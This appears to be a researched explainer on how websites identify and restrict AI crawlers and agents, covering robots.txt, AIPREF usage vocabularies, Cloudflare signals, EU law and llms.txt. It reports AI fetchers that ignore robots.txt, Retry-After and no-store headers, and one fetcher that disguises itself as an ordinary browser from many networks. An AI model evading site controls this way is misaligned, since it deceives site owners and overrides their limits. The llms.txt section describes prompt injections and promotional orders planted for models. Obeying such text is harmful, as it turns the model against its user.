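# How websites control visiting AI agents: robots.txt, signed requests, payment gates and the law

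## What a website can see and do when a program visits

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to pursue a person's goal on websites by searching, logging in, filling out forms and paying. Automated programs have visited websites since the first search engines. For most of that time there was little conflict, because search companies copied a site's pages into an index and sent readers back to the site. AI companies now also send programs to collect text for training models, to look up pages while a user waits for an answer, and to run errands. Site owners disagree about whether they want these visitors. Those who don't can respond in ways that range from a text file asking programs to stay away to a lawsuit against the company that sent them. Whichever method they choose, owners have to base their decision on the little information a program sends when it requests a page.

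### One request and its reply

When a person asks an agent to book a flight to New York, the agent first loads the airline's search page as a browser would, by sending a request to the airline's server and receiving a reply. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, divides what the server learns about a visitor into signals the visitor cannot avoid sending and signals it volunteers (*Moving past bots vs. humans*, 2026). Every visitor must send an IP address, because the server needs an address to reply to. Most also open an encrypted session, whose technical details vary slightly between programs. The user-agent string and any login credentials are voluntary.

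An IP address shows which network a request came from, such as a home internet provider or a data centre, but it is weaker evidence of who sent it. Cloud providers share addresses among their customers and reassign them over time, so a list of trusted addresses goes out of date within about a week (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*).

The user-agent string is the line in which the visiting software identifies itself. OpenAI publishes the strings that its programs send, and the one for its training crawler contains the name GPTBot. But the string is free text, so any program can copy the string of a crawler that the site allows, and a crawler likely to be blocked can identify itself as Chrome on a Mac.

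A website can learn more from cookies and logins. A cookie is a short piece of data that a server gives to a browser and that the browser sends back with each later request. The airline uses it to connect the person who chose a seat with the person who is about to pay. After a login, the cookie identifies the account. When an agent works inside the traveller's frequent-flyer account, the airline therefore knows whose account is active but may not know whether the customer or a program is clicking.

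Every reply begins with a three-digit code. Code 200 means success, and the page follows. Code 403 means the server refuses the request. Code 429 means the visitor has sent too many requests, and the server can add a line called Retry-After with the number of seconds to wait. Code 402, "Payment Required", was almost unused on the web until July 2025, when Cloudflare began a trial in which crawlers receive it along with a price.

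These codes indicate what a program should do next, but nothing forces it to comply. For *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), Chen, Canini and colleagues set up websites in the autumn of 2026, asked the search tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI about pages on them, and deliberately made some of the pages fail. After a 403, OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs stopped at one request, while xAI's sent at least four overlapping requests. When the server answered with a 429 and an instruction to wait ten seconds, none of the three waited and then tried again. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programs gave up, which at least spares an overloaded server, while xAI's sent its usual burst of requests.

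A website cannot see what happens to a page after sending it. The log entry is the same whether the page is shown to one reader or added to a collection of training data.

### Four kinds of visitor

One traveller's flight to New York can bring four kinds of program to the airline's website. Before the traveller plans the trip, a crawler may copy the airline's route and baggage pages in bulk for its operator, the company or person that runs it, to use in a search index or training corpus. When the traveller asks a chatbot whether a fare allows changes, a user-triggered fetcher collects the page the chatbot needs to answer. Booking the flight takes an agent, which may be cloud-hosted, working in a browser on its operator's servers, or local, working through a browser or program on the traveller's laptop. Lee's 2025 Cloudflare post, *The age of agents*, uses the example of a flight to New York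 to explain that agents need their own category because a crawler repeats one job for the company that owns it, while an agent takes instructions from whoever typed the request.

| Visitor | Address | User-agent string | Login | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler | Operator's data centre, often on a published list | Usually its own name (GPTBot) | None | Many pages, with nobody waiting |
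| User-triggered fetcher | Usually the operator's data centre | Usually its own name (ChatGPT-User) | None | A page or two, just after a question |
| Cloud-hosted agent | Operator's data centre, which many users share | Its own name, or an ordinary browser's | The user's, if the user signs in there | Searches, forms, checkout |
| Local agent | The user's own connection | Usually an ordinary browser's | The user's, often already active | Close to the user's own |

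Much of this holds only where operators are open about their programs. Google, for instance, publishes the name Google-Agent and a list of IP addresses for the agents that run on its servers. A site that checks both is much harder to fool than one that checks only the name. Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers also identified themselves by name, and sent one request per question from one or two cloud networks. xAI's fetcher identified itself as Safari or Chrome on a Mac. It sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from more than a thousand networks in total. When the researchers checked 100 of these requests by hand, only 38 came from hosting companies, so in a website's log the traffic would look like several people browsing from home. The site could still notice that the fetcher, like all the others in the study, didn't download the separate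 script file that a real browser would have loaded with the page.

Site owners have long treated data-centre addresses as a sign of unwanted automation, but cloud-hosted agents now visit from those addresses on behalf of customers. Meta's personal agent, Muse, runs a browser on a virtual machine in the cloud. Pogorelec (2026), in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, reported measurements of a sample of Muse's traffic by DataDome, a firm that sells protection against bots. In that sample, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and similar infrastructure, yet they rose and fell through the day as people's activity does. About 8.9% went to login, payment, account, cart and form pages. OpenAI cryptographically signs requests from its cloud browser so that sites can recognise them, and in *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* it asks partner sites to let that browser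 through to sign-in and checkout.

A local agent is the hardest kind to tell apart from a person. When Claude or Gemini drives the traveller's own Chrome browser, the request comes from the same laptop, over the same connection and with the same cookies, as if the traveller had clicked. Cloudflare argues that there is no meaningful difference between an assistant that books concert tickets and the person who would otherwise have booked them. This seems right for a single request. Over a whole visit, a site can still study the timing of clicks and keystrokes, but people who use screen readers or automate small chores also depart from the usual patterns, so unusual timing is poor evidence of an agent. The agent's operator could have it declare itself, but the airline doesn't control that decision.

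### Why sites leave the filtering to someone else

Few airlines, and almost no small shops, sort their visitors on their own. Many hire a content delivery network (CDN), a company whose servers stand between a site and its visitors. The traveller's request goes first to a nearby CDN server, which can answer from a stored copy, pass the request on to the airline or turn it away. Site owners first bought this service for speed and for protection against floods of hostile traffic, but it also suits bot filtering, because a CDN can compare a visitor's behaviour across a great many sites, while the airline has only its own log. A CDN can also keep one directory of known programs up to date for all its customers. Rijo notes that it can fetch the key for checking a signature just once and use it for every site behind it.

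For a small site, convenience probably matters more than any of this. Since July 2026, every Cloudflare customer, including those on the free plan, has been able to manage three groups of visitors from a settings page: Search, Agent and Training. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker) defines "Agent" broadly enough to cover both chatbots' fetchers and programs that control a browser, so the same switch applies to a chatbot reading the baggage rules and an agent comparing fares for a buyer.

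CDNs therefore have considerable influence. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, puts Cloudflare's share at more than 20% of the web and 36% of the most-visited sites. *Building an open Agentic Internet*, by Galilee, Papper and Galloni, describes the company as a neutral layer that publishers, merchants and agent builders can all trust. But Cloudflare does business with all of them, renting out browsers for agents while selling tools that block and charge agents, so its accounts of what the web needs call for some caution. Most sites have no visible defence. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports that a bot-protection product was detected on about 19% of 29.9 million business domains in September 2026. The most common was reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs, which in many cases probably protects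 little more than a contact form.

### How much of the traffic is automated

Automated programs made 35.49% of all requests on Cloudflare's network in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's reading of the company's public statistics. A higher figure that is often repeated counts only requests for HTML, the document that holds a page's text, excluding the many images and scripts that people's browsers load. By that measure, automated programs made 57.4% of requests in early June 2026, according to PPC Land's *US sends 53.5% of global bot traffic, Decodo analysis finds*.

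In 2025, people made only 43.5% of HTML requests and programs made the rest, according to Cloudflare's own figures in PPC Land's *AI crawlers now consume 4.2% of web traffic as internet grows 19%*. These figures contradict Weiss and colleagues, who wrote that non-human traffic passed half of all internet traffic for the first time in 2026. The programs' majority was nearly the same size in both years.

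User-triggered visits are a small but fast-growing part of AI traffic. Cloudflare recorded a more than fifteenfold rise in "user action" crawling during 2025, but by TechnologyChecker's count the category made up only 3.66% of AI crawling on its network in the third quarter of 2026. That figure may be too low. In September, the program that fetches pages for users of Anthropic's Claude made 5.72% of requests from all Cloudflare-verified bots. The two shares have different bases, but they are hard to reconcile unless Cloudflare files much of Claude's fetching under another purpose. On the network of Fastly, another CDN, user-triggered fetchers accounted for about a fifth of AI bot traffic by mid-2025, according to Chen and colleagues.

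Agents that operate a browser are rarer still. DataDome counted nearly 25 billion requests from "AI agents" on its customers' sites in the third quarter of 2026, but it uses the label for crawlers too, and two of Meta's crawlers made half the requests. What DataDome calls agentic browsers made 58.2 million requests in September, a third of them from Muse, up from 12.5 million in August. The September figure is about 0.7% of the average monthly total. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* reports a similar proportion from HUMAN Security, which protects some 1,200 companies and found that agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in 2025. Both counts depend on recognising the agent, and a local agent that passes for its user is counted as a person, so the true share is higher by some unknown amount.

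### Five things a site can do

The owner of a site can state a wish, check a visitor's identity, refuse or slow it down, charge it, or sue its operator.

Websites usually state which pages programs may read in a text file called robots.txt. The file works only if the program's operator chooses to follow it. OpenAI warns that the rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a person started the visit, and Google says in its documentation that its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore them.

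Checking identity also depends on the operator, who must first publish a list of addresses or a key for verifying signatures. A site can then confirm the identity of programs whose operators want them recognized. It can also catch some impostors, such as a program that claims to be GPTBot but connects from an address outside OpenAI's list. The check can't identify a program that claims to be an ordinary browser.

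A site can refuse a visitor without its cooperation by withholding the page. It can also slow a visitor down without cooperation, as long as the server enforces the limit itself. Blocking only the intended visitor is harder. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains that cloud-hosted agents send requests from a small range of addresses and run identical software, so a site that blocks the source of an attack may also block every honest user of the same agent. If the agent runs on a user's own device, the block affects that user. Site owners are still refusing more requests. TechnologyChecker found that 37.26% of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network received a status code in the 400s in the third quarter of 2026, up from 14.39% a year before. It counts all of these as blocks, which somewhat overstates the share because the 400s include the 404 code for a missing page.

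A server can on its own withhold a page until someone pays, but it gets paid only if the visiting program can read the price and has both funds and permission to spend them. For any other program, a 402 (Payment Required) response has the same effect as a 403 (Forbidden).

A site owner can also sue without the visitor's consent, but must first find out whom to sue. A lawsuit can address how someone uses a page after it has left the site, which no server can control. Akamai, another CDN, notes that publishers including The New York Times and Ziff Davis have sued OpenAI for copyright infringement over the training of its models. Copyright law fits the case of a publisher whose articles a crawler has copied, but an airline that objects to an agent inside a customer's account would have to argue that the agent had no right to use the airline's computers.

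## robots.txt and the attempt to extend it to AI uses

A student at MIT wrote the first known crawler in 1993 to measure the growth of the web, according to *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). In 1994 Martijn Koster proposed robots.txt, a file at the root of a website, as a way to admit well-behaved crawlers and turn away the rest. It remained an informal custom until 2022, when the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9309. The standard includes a warning that the rules "are not a form of access authorization", quoted in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026), which counts how many sites use them.

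### Reading a short file

Suppose an airline publishes this file:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /account/
Disallow: /fares/
Allow: /fares/rules

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The file has two groups of rules, and each group opens with the name of the program it applies to. The asterisk stands for any program that has no group of its own. A Disallow line is a request that the program not fetch any address that begins with the given text, and an Allow line makes an exception. If two lines match the same address, the longer one applies.

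OAI-SearchBot, which collects pages for ChatGPT's search results, finds no group with its name, so it follows the first group. It may read the baggage page, because no line matches that page. It should skip /fares/new-york but may read /fares/rules, because the Allow line is longer than the Disallow line above it.

GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler, has its own group, so it ignores the first one. Every address on the site begins with a slash, so "Disallow: /" is a request for GPTBot to fetch nothing.

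ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when somebody asks ChatGPT about it, also has no group of its own in this file. The file gives it the same permissions as the search crawler, so it may look up whether a fare allows changes but not what the fare costs. OpenAI doesn't promise that ChatGPT-User will follow these rules.

A crawler that has its own named group follows only that group and ignores the general one, which makes mistakes easy. If the airline wanted to do well in ChatGPT's search results and added a group for OAI-SearchBot containing only "Allow: /", it would also open /account/ to that crawler. Under RFC 9309, a crawler that gets a 404 or even a 403 when it requests robots.txt may treat the whole site as open, but one that gets a server error in the 500s should treat the whole site as closed. A firewall that refuses a crawler's request for the file with a 403 therefore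 frees the crawler, under the standard, to ignore every restriction in it.

The site owner also has to know each program's name. The large AI companies have made this somewhat easier by using separate names for separate jobs. Anthropic, for instance, uses ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for pages that a user asks about. Google-Extended is a name that a site can list in robots.txt to refuse some later uses of its pages in Google's generative models. No separate crawler uses that name, and Googlebot fetches the pages either way.

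Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 startup companies' sites on 7 October 2026 and found that 467 named no AI crawler. Eighteen blocked at least one training crawler, and three blocked an AI search crawler. These companies want customers to find them, so the figures are a poor guide to news publishers, which have blocked AI crawlers much more often. Mehri and colleagues run a business that measures how visible companies are in AI answers.

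### Who obeys the file

Kim and colleagues recorded about 3.9 million requests to 36 of their university's websites over some 40 days in February and March 2025. They tested stricter rules on only one of those sites, a busy one, where support staff replaced the robots.txt file every two weeks. The first version left almost everything open and served as a baseline. The second set a requested wait of 30 seconds between pages, using a Crawl-delay line, which is common but not part of RFC 9309. The third allowed most programs into only one directory, and the fourth closed the whole site to them. Eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot, were exempt from the restrictions in the last two versions.

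For each program, the researchers calculated what share of its behaviour was consistent with the rules, from 0 to 1.

| Visitor | 30-second delay | One directory only | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, weighted by traffic | 0.618 | 0.314 | 0.261 |
| GPTBot (OpenAI, training) | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
| ClaudeBot (Anthropic, training) | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI, user-triggered) | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
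| Applebot (Apple, search) | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| Headless browsers | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

From the averages, the researchers conclude that programs obey strict rules less often than mild ones. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the three scores measure different things. For the delay score, the researchers counted gaps of at least 30 seconds between requests and gave a full score to any visitor that came only once. Many programs already left gaps that long before anyone asked them to. The delay scores in the first column therefore partly reward programs for visiting rarely.

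The pattern reverses for AI companies' own crawlers. When the site was closed, GPTBot, ClaudeBot and ChatGPT-User requested only robots.txt. Headless browsers, which run without a window and are often used by scrapers that don't identify themselves, ignored the file almost entirely. The low scores of GPTBot and ChatGPT-User in the middle column are harder to explain. These two programs may have been using an old copy of the file. On the three sites where the researchers measured how often programs checked the file, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it again within a week, and each version of the stricter-rules test lasted only two weeks. Forged names probably explain little. Kim and colleagues found signs of impersonation for 18 well-known programs, but in small numbers, such as 33 of the 9,103 requests in Googlebot's name. Their university's filters may have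 removed other impostors before the researchers could count them.

By the autumn of 2026, ChatGPT-User had apparently stopped requesting robots.txt. Chen and colleagues, in the study that also tested how AI search tools react to errors, put a unique tag in the address of every test page to identify which company's program requested it. They report that OpenAI and xAI do not honor robots.txt, but they base this on whether each program requested the file. The file on their two test sites allowed every crawler to visit every page, so no program could have violated it.

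ChatGPT-User never requested robots.txt, which is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's fetcher doesn't follow it. A program that hasn't read the rules can follow them only by accident or by using a copy fetched by another of the company's crawlers, and OpenAI's own documentation makes the second explanation unlikely. The evidence on xAI is much weaker. Its fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser, and the researchers could not add their tag to the address of robots.txt, so they would not have recognised a request for the file if xAI had made one. Anthropic's Claude-User had read the file within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests, and it kept each copy for 60 to 70 minutes. This shows that Claude-User reads the rules, but the study had no Disallow line to test whether it obeys them.

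| | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested robots.txt | No | Yes | Unknown | Not tested |
| Identified itself by name | Yes | Yes | No | Not reported |
| Waited when Retry-After asked it to | No | No | No | Not tested |
| Used a stored page to answer another customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Delay before a changed page reached answers | About 30 minutes | A day or more | A day or more | Usually almost none |

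The table has gaps for Google because its tool often failed on the test sites, and the researchers left it out of most of the controlled tests. Google's last two entries come from its consumer app and public data feeds. The researchers also tried ten consumer apps by hand, and only one clearly requested robots.txt before fetching its first page.

### What happens to a page after the fetch

To find out whether companies reuse pages they have already fetched, Chen and colleagues hid several codes in each test page. They asked a service for one code, then used another account to ask for a different code on the same page. If the second answer was right and their server had received no new request, the service must have kept the page. The OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI APIs reused pages in every completed trial. Among the consumer apps, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's Le Chat reused pages across accounts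 every time, and Grok did so in two trials out of three. DeepSeek, Qwen and Meta AI fetched the page again for each question.

Websites already have a way to limit such reuse. They can send a Cache-Control header with each page to specify how long a copy stays valid or, with the value "no-store", to request that the recipient not keep one. The researchers tried 19 settings. OpenAI used its copy for about half an hour regardless of the setting, and xAI never fetched a new one during the 80-minute test. Anthropic also ignored the header until mid-October, when it began refetching no-store pages for each question.

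The airline's log therefore no longer shows how many people have used a page, because one request may serve one answer or several thousand. This matters to publishers that charge for each fetch. Corrections are also slow to appear in answers. After a test page changed, about 60% of OpenAI's follow-up answers still gave the old text, even though its program had just downloaded the new version. Anthropic kept describing a repaired page as broken for as long as the researchers checked, up to about 11 hours. A new line in robots.txt presumably does not affect copies a company already holds.

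### Is a fetch for a person crawling?

OpenAI exempts ChatGPT-User from robots.txt on the grounds that a human starts each visit, so the program isn't crawling automatically. RFC 9309 gives this some support. Its rules are for crawlers, which it describes as automated clients, and it does not mention user-triggered fetches. Browsers don't check robots.txt before opening a page, and it would be strange if a traveller could open the fares page in Chrome but could not ask an assistant to read it out. Site owners also wrote many of their rules with search engines in mind. The airline may have closed /fares/ to stop crawlers from requesting every combination of route and date, and may not object to a customer's assistant checking a single price.

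Chen and colleagues reply that an AI company's fetcher arguably falls under robots.txt because it gives the page to software, whereas a browser gives it to the user. The AI's user reads a rewritten version and seldom visits the source. In a Pew Research Center study they cite, people who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link inside it only 1% of the time. They also cite an audit in which a single question to a chatbot could set off 10 to 40 fetches, more pages than most people would open themselves.

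Their findings on reuse seem to me a stronger reply than either of these.

A company that fetches a page to answer one person's question, then stores it and uses it to answer other people's questions, is doing much the same as a search engine. An agent that opens a traveller's own booking has a better claim to the exemption, because the page is of no use to anyone else.

The companies disagree about whether robots.txt applies to fetches that a user requests. Google agrees with OpenAI that it need not, while Anthropic says that its bots respect the file even for these fetches. xAI's documentation doesn't state a position. Anthropic's practice suggests that compliance adds little traffic, about one extra request per site per hour. But an assistant that complies may refuse to read a page that its user can open.

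### From naming crawlers to naming uses

A rule in robots.txt applies to a program, but many site owners care about how their pages are used. They may want to appear in search results but not to supply training data, and a single crawler can collect pages for both. In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group to give sites a standard way to express such preferences. The IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) describes the group's plan to agree, by August 2025, on a short vocabulary of uses and a way to attach it to pages.

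The attachment is a new line called Content-Usage. With the labels from the group's August 2026 vocabulary, the airline could write:

```
User-agent: *
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Allow: /
```

The last line lets any program fetch any page. In the middle line, the site owner asks anyone who receives the pages not to train AI models on them, but permits their use in search. A server can also send these preferences in a header with an individual page, so different pages can have different terms.

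The group found it much harder to agree on the vocabulary than on the line. In 2025 it held a last call, the final round of comments before a draft goes forward for approval, and the draft failed. According to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated record of the November meetings, members disagreed about what search is. Search companies explained that they use AI models to produce ordinary results and train models to do so, so a site's refusal of AI training might conflict with its permission for search. The group described itself as "back to square one" and moved its deadline to August 2026.

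At a meeting in Zürich that October, members tried to define the categories by what a system produces instead of what goes into it (Open Future, *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting*, 2026). One proposed category, "automated processing", would have let a site refuse every automated use at once. Supporters wanted it because nobody can list future uses in advance. Critics pointed out that it would also cover screen readers and captioning tools for disabled people. The group failed to agree and set the category aside, along with another for AI output.

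*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two categories left in its seventh version, published on 19 August 2026. AI model training means using a page to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. Search means selecting pages and sending users to them, with a link to the original and excerpts that help users judge whether a result is relevant. Summaries don't count as search. A search company may still train models on the pages if it uses those models only for search. Each category can be allowed, disallowed or unknown, and if two statements conflict, the more restrictive one applies unless the parties have another way to settle it. The draft carries a warning that none of this reflects consensus.

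With only those two categories, a site could not object to what publishers in the group worried about most, a chatbot that fetches an article and answers from it. Publishers told the group in April 2026 that this fetching was replacing search traffic, and complained that garbled "Frankenstein recipes" were appearing under their names, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). An opposing member argued that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. 日高's *「検索はOK、学習はNG」をrobots.txtに書く草案* (2026) reported that version 08 followed within a month and has three categories. AI観測ラボ's *robots.txtで「AI学習に使わないで」と伝えられる？* (2026) lists them as AI training, AI answers and search. None of the three covers an agent that logs in and buys a ticket.

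*Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026), the companion draft, had meanwhile stalled. In April the group planned to restart discussion of it, and its fifth version appeared on the same day as the seventh version of Keller and Thomson's draft. The August deadline passed without a standard, and both documents were still drafts at the end of October.

### The shared opt-out of October 2026

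Four AI companies then moved to support a single robots.txt instruction that refuses only AI training. *One robots.txt line, four AI companies* (Kessler, 2026) reports that on 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI each announced that they would honor the instruction, and an Anthropic engineer told an IETF mailing list that his company had begun building support for it. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic proposed the instruction.

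Kelley's *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal* uses an ordinary robots.txt group instead of a Content-Usage line. The site puts the name of a purpose where a crawler's name would go, and the Disallow lines under it list the pages that the site doesn't want used for training. The name works like Google-Extended, except that several companies recognise it. Existing software can already read this kind of group, and crawlers that don't support the name will skip the group.

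What the instruction covers will vary somewhat by company. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at Google it will also cover grounding, in which Gemini consults pages while composing an answer. Microsoft is retiring its older method, and sites that rely on it will lose their opt-out on 1 March 2027 unless they switch. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) criticises the announcements for not explaining how they relate to the continuing standards work and to the wider dispute over publishers, search and competition. That dispute matters here because a site can't easily refuse a company that also controls its search traffic. Kelley's document is one person's proposal, and the announcements bind only the companies that made them. Still, four large companies have promised to act on the proposal, a commitment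 the working group's own drafts had not secured in almost two years.

### Cloudflare's Content Signals

Cloudflare had already introduced its own vocabulary. Its Content-Signal line also goes in robots.txt and covers search, AI training and AI input (using a page to help a model answer a question). The syntax differs slightly from the IETF draft's, with "search=yes" instead of "search=y". The larger difference is that Cloudflare, as a single company, could decide on a category for AI input while the working group was still arguing about it. In April, a member of the group said Cloudflare had designed that category to be compatible with AIPREF.

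Cloudflare can also spread its signal without persuading each site owner, because it manages robots.txt files for customers and announced that it would add the line to them. This makes it harder to tell whether a signal expresses the site owner's wishes or Cloudflare's. Mehri and colleagues found Content-Signal lines on 26 of their 569 startup sites (4.6%), but did not test whether any AI company acts on them. Cloudflare can block a crawler that ignores the line, but blocking is a separate service and does not control how a page is used after a crawler has collected it.

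### Why there is no enforcement, and what the law can add

The IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* charter excludes technical enforcement from the group's work, partly because a server cannot detect whether the recipient of a page trains a model on it. The group has therefore separated access, which robots.txt and other controls deal with, from use, which the new preferences describe.

The other reason is that a preference may come from someone with no right to impose it. The IETF's 2025 progress report says that an AI company shouldn't follow every preference blindly, but also that the absence of an objection doesn't excuse it from checking whether it may use a work. An earlier version of the vocabulary listed reasons for overriding a preference, including accessibility, research and preservation. Some members wanted to keep such a list to reassure cautious libraries and universities, while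 others thought legislators should write any exceptions. Under the August version, the recipient decides whether to follow a preference, and the law determines the consequences.

In the European Union, a line in robots.txt may decide whether copying a work was lawful, even though it is only a request under the IETF's rules. The EU's 2019 copyright directive permits text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. Rightsholders can do this for online material with a machine-readable statement. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting these reservations, and companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to following robots.txt.

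It is less clear whether the new signals will have the same effect. At the November 2025 meeting, one participant argued that the European Commission would probably treat an IETF standard as binding through the code of practice, especially if it extended robots.txt. Paul Keller, one of the vocabulary's two authors, disputed that EU law refers to the group's work or makes it mandatory. Both arguments have some merit. The directive does not prescribe a format, but Illyes and Thomson's draft would formally update RFC 9309, so companies that have promised to follow robots.txt might find that their promise also covers the new signals.

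The vocabulary also fits EU law imperfectly. At a June 2025 meeting, Keller warned that EU copyright holders needed a broad category roughly equivalent to text and data mining (Rada, 2025, minutes of the *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*). The group later dropped its broad category. A site that writes "train-ai=n" now objects to the training of generative models, which is only part of what the directive allows a rightsholder to reserve.

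The person who owns the rights to a work may not control the robots.txt file that covers it. A photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's website can't edit the newspaper's file, and Keller and Thomson note that a preference in that file shows only that it came from the server. If the newspaper permits training that the photographer would refuse, an AI company that relies on the file alone could be copying the pictures without permission. If the newspaper refuses training that the photographer has already licensed, the licence would probably prevail, because the draft recognises that an agreement between the parties can override a signal.

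## Files written for agents: llms.txt and permission manifests

robots.txt and the AIPREF drafts cover which pages a program may fetch and what its operator may do with them afterwards. An agent sent to buy a book needs other information. It has to find the delivery terms, and it has to know whether the shop objects to a program pressing the button that pays. Developers have proposed a different file for each need: llms.txt is a guide to a site's contents, and agent-permissions.json is a list of rules for what an agent may do on its pages.

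### What goes into an llms.txt file

A web page carries menus, advertisements and scripts that a language model has to read past, which costs time and money. Howard (2024), in *The /llms.txt file, v2*, therefore proposed that sites also publish a short overview in Markdown, a way of writing headings and links in plain text. Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the AI company Answer.AI, revised the proposal in August 2026. A second-hand bookshop could write this:

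```
# Harbour Books

> Second-hand bookshop in Bristol. Ships within the UK only.

Stock changes hourly, so check a book's own page for its price.

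## Buying

- [Delivery](https://harbour.example/delivery.md): Costs and times
- [Returns](https://harbour.example/returns.md): 30 days, buyer pays postage

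## Optional

- [History of the shop](https://harbour.example/about.md)
```

The format requires only the title, marked with a single #. The line after the ">" sums up the site. Each ## heading starts a list of links, and a note after a link describes the linked page. By convention, an agent short of space can skip the links under "Optional". The links end in .md because Howard also asks sites to publish a Markdown copy of each useful page.

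When a customer asks about returns, the agent should read this file, pick the second link and fetch only that page. Under the 2024 version, the agent could find the file only by guessing its address. Howard's notes on the revision, *Changes* (2026), explain that any page can now link to the llms.txt file that covers it. A file can also cover one part of a site, such as /docs/.

The llms.txt format has no way to grant or refuse access. It has no equivalent of a Disallow line, and an agent that never opens the file breaks no rule. If the shop's robots.txt disallows /returns.md, the link above doesn't override that. In *From robots.txt to ai.txt*, Hoffmann, Goergens and colleagues examined about 4 million domains and found that some llms.txt files link to content that the site's access rules block.

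### Why estimates of adoption differ

Estimates from 2026 of the share of sites with an llms.txt file range from about 1% to 28%. The highest comes from *We Analyzed 137K Sites* by Linehan (2026), who works for Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) has a much larger sample, because Common Crawl archives the web for researchers and could add the file's address to its crawl. Rankability's *llms.txt Adoption Research Report* (2026) covers the most popular domains. PPC Land's *llms.txt adoption rises 8.8x but 97% of files get zero AI requests* reports a count by Originality.ai.

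| Source | Sites checked | Share with a file |
|---|---|---|
| Linehan | 137,210 domains of Ahrefs customers | 28% |
| Common Crawl | About 4.9 million addresses, nearly all a random sample of hosts it can fetch | 11.7% |
| Rankability | 10,000 most popular domains | 8.3% |
| PPC Land (Originality.ai) | More than 3 million sites | About 1.2% |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of sites. Ahrefs customers pay attention to search rankings, and marketers have promoted llms.txt as a way to appear in chatbots' answers, so Linehan treats 28% as an upper bound. The website builder Wix generates a file for every site it hosts, and its sites supplied 41% of the files that Common Crawl collected. Without them, the share in Common Crawl's sample would drop to roughly 7%.

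The result depends almost as much on what counts as a file. Of the llms.txt addresses that Common Crawl tried, 22.3% returned a success code, but only about half of those returned plain text or Markdown. Many of the others sent an ordinary web page, which some sites do for any address they don't recognise, and some sent a copy of robots.txt. Counting success codes alone would have nearly doubled the result. Rankability's figure is probably too low, because its total of 10,000 domains includes 4,211 that gave no clear answer. Among the rest, 14.3% had a file.

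### Who reads the files and what they contain

Linehan also checked the traffic logs and found that 97% of the roughly 38,000 domains with a file received no requests for it in May 2026. The other 3% received about 22,000 requests in total. Named AI tools made 19.5% of those requests, and Ahrefs' own crawlers made more than a tenth.

Howard writes that coding agents use the files reliably. That may be true despite the empty logs, since coding agents have more reason to visit software documentation than, say, a florist's site. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, requested the files more often than any AI search or assistant bot in Linehan's data. Linehan did not test whether its visits were concentrated on documentation, or whether any program acted on what it fetched. Google tells site owners in its search guidance that the file is unnecessary, but an experimental audit in its Chrome browser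 checks for one. John Mueller of Google called llms.txt a "temporary crutch" for coding tools.

Common Crawl examined the contents of 584,107 llms.txt files and found that about two-thirds came from templates. Half had the full structure of title, summary and lists of links. Almost a quarter had no links, though the format is meant to provide them. Common Crawl's longer report on the same files, *What is actually inside llms.txt*, adds that 44.4% give an address for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI models to call outside tools. Nearly all of these files are on Wix sites. A common use of llms.txt is therefore to direct agents away from a site's pages to a service that Wix provides.

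Some owners write rules in the file anyway. About 6.6% of the files contain policy language, such as rate limits or copyright notices, and in 32 of them the owner refuses access to CCBot, Common Crawl's own crawler. Common Crawl was able to check robots.txt on 31 of those 32 sites, and none of them blocked CCBot. The file on one site, proform.com, lists CCBot as blocked "in robots.txt", but the site's robots.txt allows the crawler. A crawler that follows robots.txt will therefore collect these sites even if their owners believe they have refused it.

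A few files contain instructions for the model that reads them. Common Crawl's word search found 3,793 with mild steering, such as a request to focus on certain pages, and 102 with promotion, such as an order always to recommend the company's product. Ten matched the patterns of prompt injection, in which someone plants text to make a model abandon its user's instructions. The researchers read all ten and judged four to be real. One contained an order to behave like a dog and fetch another page. All four were written by people making a point. The researchers found no criminal use, although a word search will miss attacks phrased in unexpected ways.

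### Three formats called ai.txt

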